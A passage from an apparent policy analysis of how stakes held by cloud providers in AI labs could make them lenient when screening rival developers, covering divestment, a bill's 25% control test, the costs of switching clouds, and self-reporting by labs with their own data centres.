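If the provider sold only its stake, its $4 billion loss would become a $1 billion gain. A government that wants to remove both ties should therefore separate the lab first, or do both at once.

The provider would still eventually have to give up its stake in the developer to deal with leniency. A provider with no lab of its own but a 10% stake in a developer loses $7 billion by stopping that developer, even if the developer has broken the rules. Without the stake, it loses $2 billion. Any supplier, including a bank, is reluctant to lose a large customer, and penalties could more easily outweigh this smaller loss. The provider would also have to give up any stake in a different lab, because it could profit when users moved there.

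Ramzanali's bill would not cover every stake. It defines control as holding at least 25% of a company's shares, profits or assets, among other tests. That would include Microsoft's share of OpenAI if it is still about 27%. The bill treats a smaller holding as a "beneficial interest" only if the investor can influence the company's strategy or see competitively sensitive information. Google and Amazon might be able to keep their non-voting shares in Anthropic by giving up access to such information. Their profits would still depend on Anthropic's value, so they would still have a reason to be lenient.

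A law that counted every economic stake would avoid that gap, but it would have to let companies sell their stakes gradually. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone was worth more than $200 billion in autumn 2026, and forcing Amazon to sell it within a year could push down Anthropic's share price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

### Can developers simply leave?

A developer that can quickly move elsewhere needs these laws less. The hyperscalers began waiving data-transfer fees for departing customers in 2024, but Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that this changed little. They cite a report for the European Commission that put the one-time cost of transferring data at less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. Customers pay much more to reorganise their data, run two systems during the move and buy duplicate software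 licences. An AI developer may also have to rewrite software for different chips.

Specialist clouds have become a real alternative, and Hogg and Bulla describe them as key contributors to frontier labs' computing power. But they can be unreliable, as Anthropic's contracts with Lambda and Nscale show. Some also have conflicts of their own. OpenAI is a customer of CoreWeave, one of the largest specialists, and Ramzanali lists it among CoreWeave's investors, so CoreWeave would have a conflict if it had to screen one of OpenAI's competitors.

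Some of the newest suppliers of computing power compete directly with their customers. Hogg and Bulla report that Meta and SpaceX have started selling it while expanding their own AI businesses. Their machines ease the shortage, which makes it harder for any one supplier to hurt a customer. But a company that rents out spare machines may want them back when its own lab grows, and SpaceX's exit terms with Anthropic allow it to reclaim them.

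Using several suppliers protects some workloads better than others. Suppose a developer divides its machines equally among four clouds and one of them suspends it. The developer loses a quarter of its capacity, but it can send users' requests to the other three clouds if it has prepared its software for their chips. A large training run usually can't be divided among clouds, so if it was on the suspended one, all of it stops. The developer then has to find a free cluster of similar size before it can continue the run from the last saved copy.

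Anthropic has gone further than most developers in spreading its work across suppliers, but in October 2026 about four fifths of its committed cloud spending was with competitors. The planned rent for its new leased data centres is about a third of what it has committed to spend with those competitors, although the contracts cover different periods.

A developer with its own data centres avoids being screened by competitors, but it may avoid screening altogether. Anthropic's leased sites are harder to classify because outside partners will build and run them. A screening law could treat those partners as compute providers and require them to report Anthropic's runs. If the law treated Anthropic as the operator, Anthropic would report on itself, and the government would need its own inspectors or meters to check the reports.
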